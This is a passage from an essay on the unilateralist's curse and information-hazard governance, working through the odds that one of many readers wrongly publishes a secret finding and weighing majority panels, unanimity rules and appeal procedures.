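A single well-meaning member could undo everyone else's restraint. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group whose members all care only about the common good and can each take some action that affects the others. If each member follows their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to make it happen.

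*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item less. In the same way, the first member to publish a secret is likely to be the one who most underestimates its danger.

The effect grows quickly with the number of readers. Suppose publication would be harmful, and each reader independently has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be good. By the same arithmetic as for noticing errors, the chance that at least one reader reaches that conclusion is 45% for the 30 full readers in the Lisbon case and 84% for the 90 who know how the flaw works. If a three-person panel decided by majority, the chance that it would wrongly favour publication would be about 0.1%. The 2% is invented, and many people who disagreed with a restriction would still keep their promise.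 Readers who have discussed a finding tend to make the same mistakes, so the panel would be less reliable than calculated.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. A network could make conformity easier by giving dissenters a quick appeal and a short wait. Someone who disagrees with the panel in March may accept a June release date but is less likely to accept an indefinite restriction.

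The rules could just as easily make release too hard. If every reader had to agree before a release, one overcautious person could block it. With 30 readers and a 2% chance that each wrongly objected, a harmless finding would stay secret 45% of the time. Conjecture's rule has this weakness because it requires all members of a secret project to agree before opening it. A majority vote would avoid both problems better than letting any one person publish or block a finding.

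The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who ask for restraint can also be wrong, as Inman later thought the NSA had been about academic cryptography. A dissenting member may have noticed something the panel missed, so the panel should have to answer the objection in writing and show the exchange to whoever hears the appeal.
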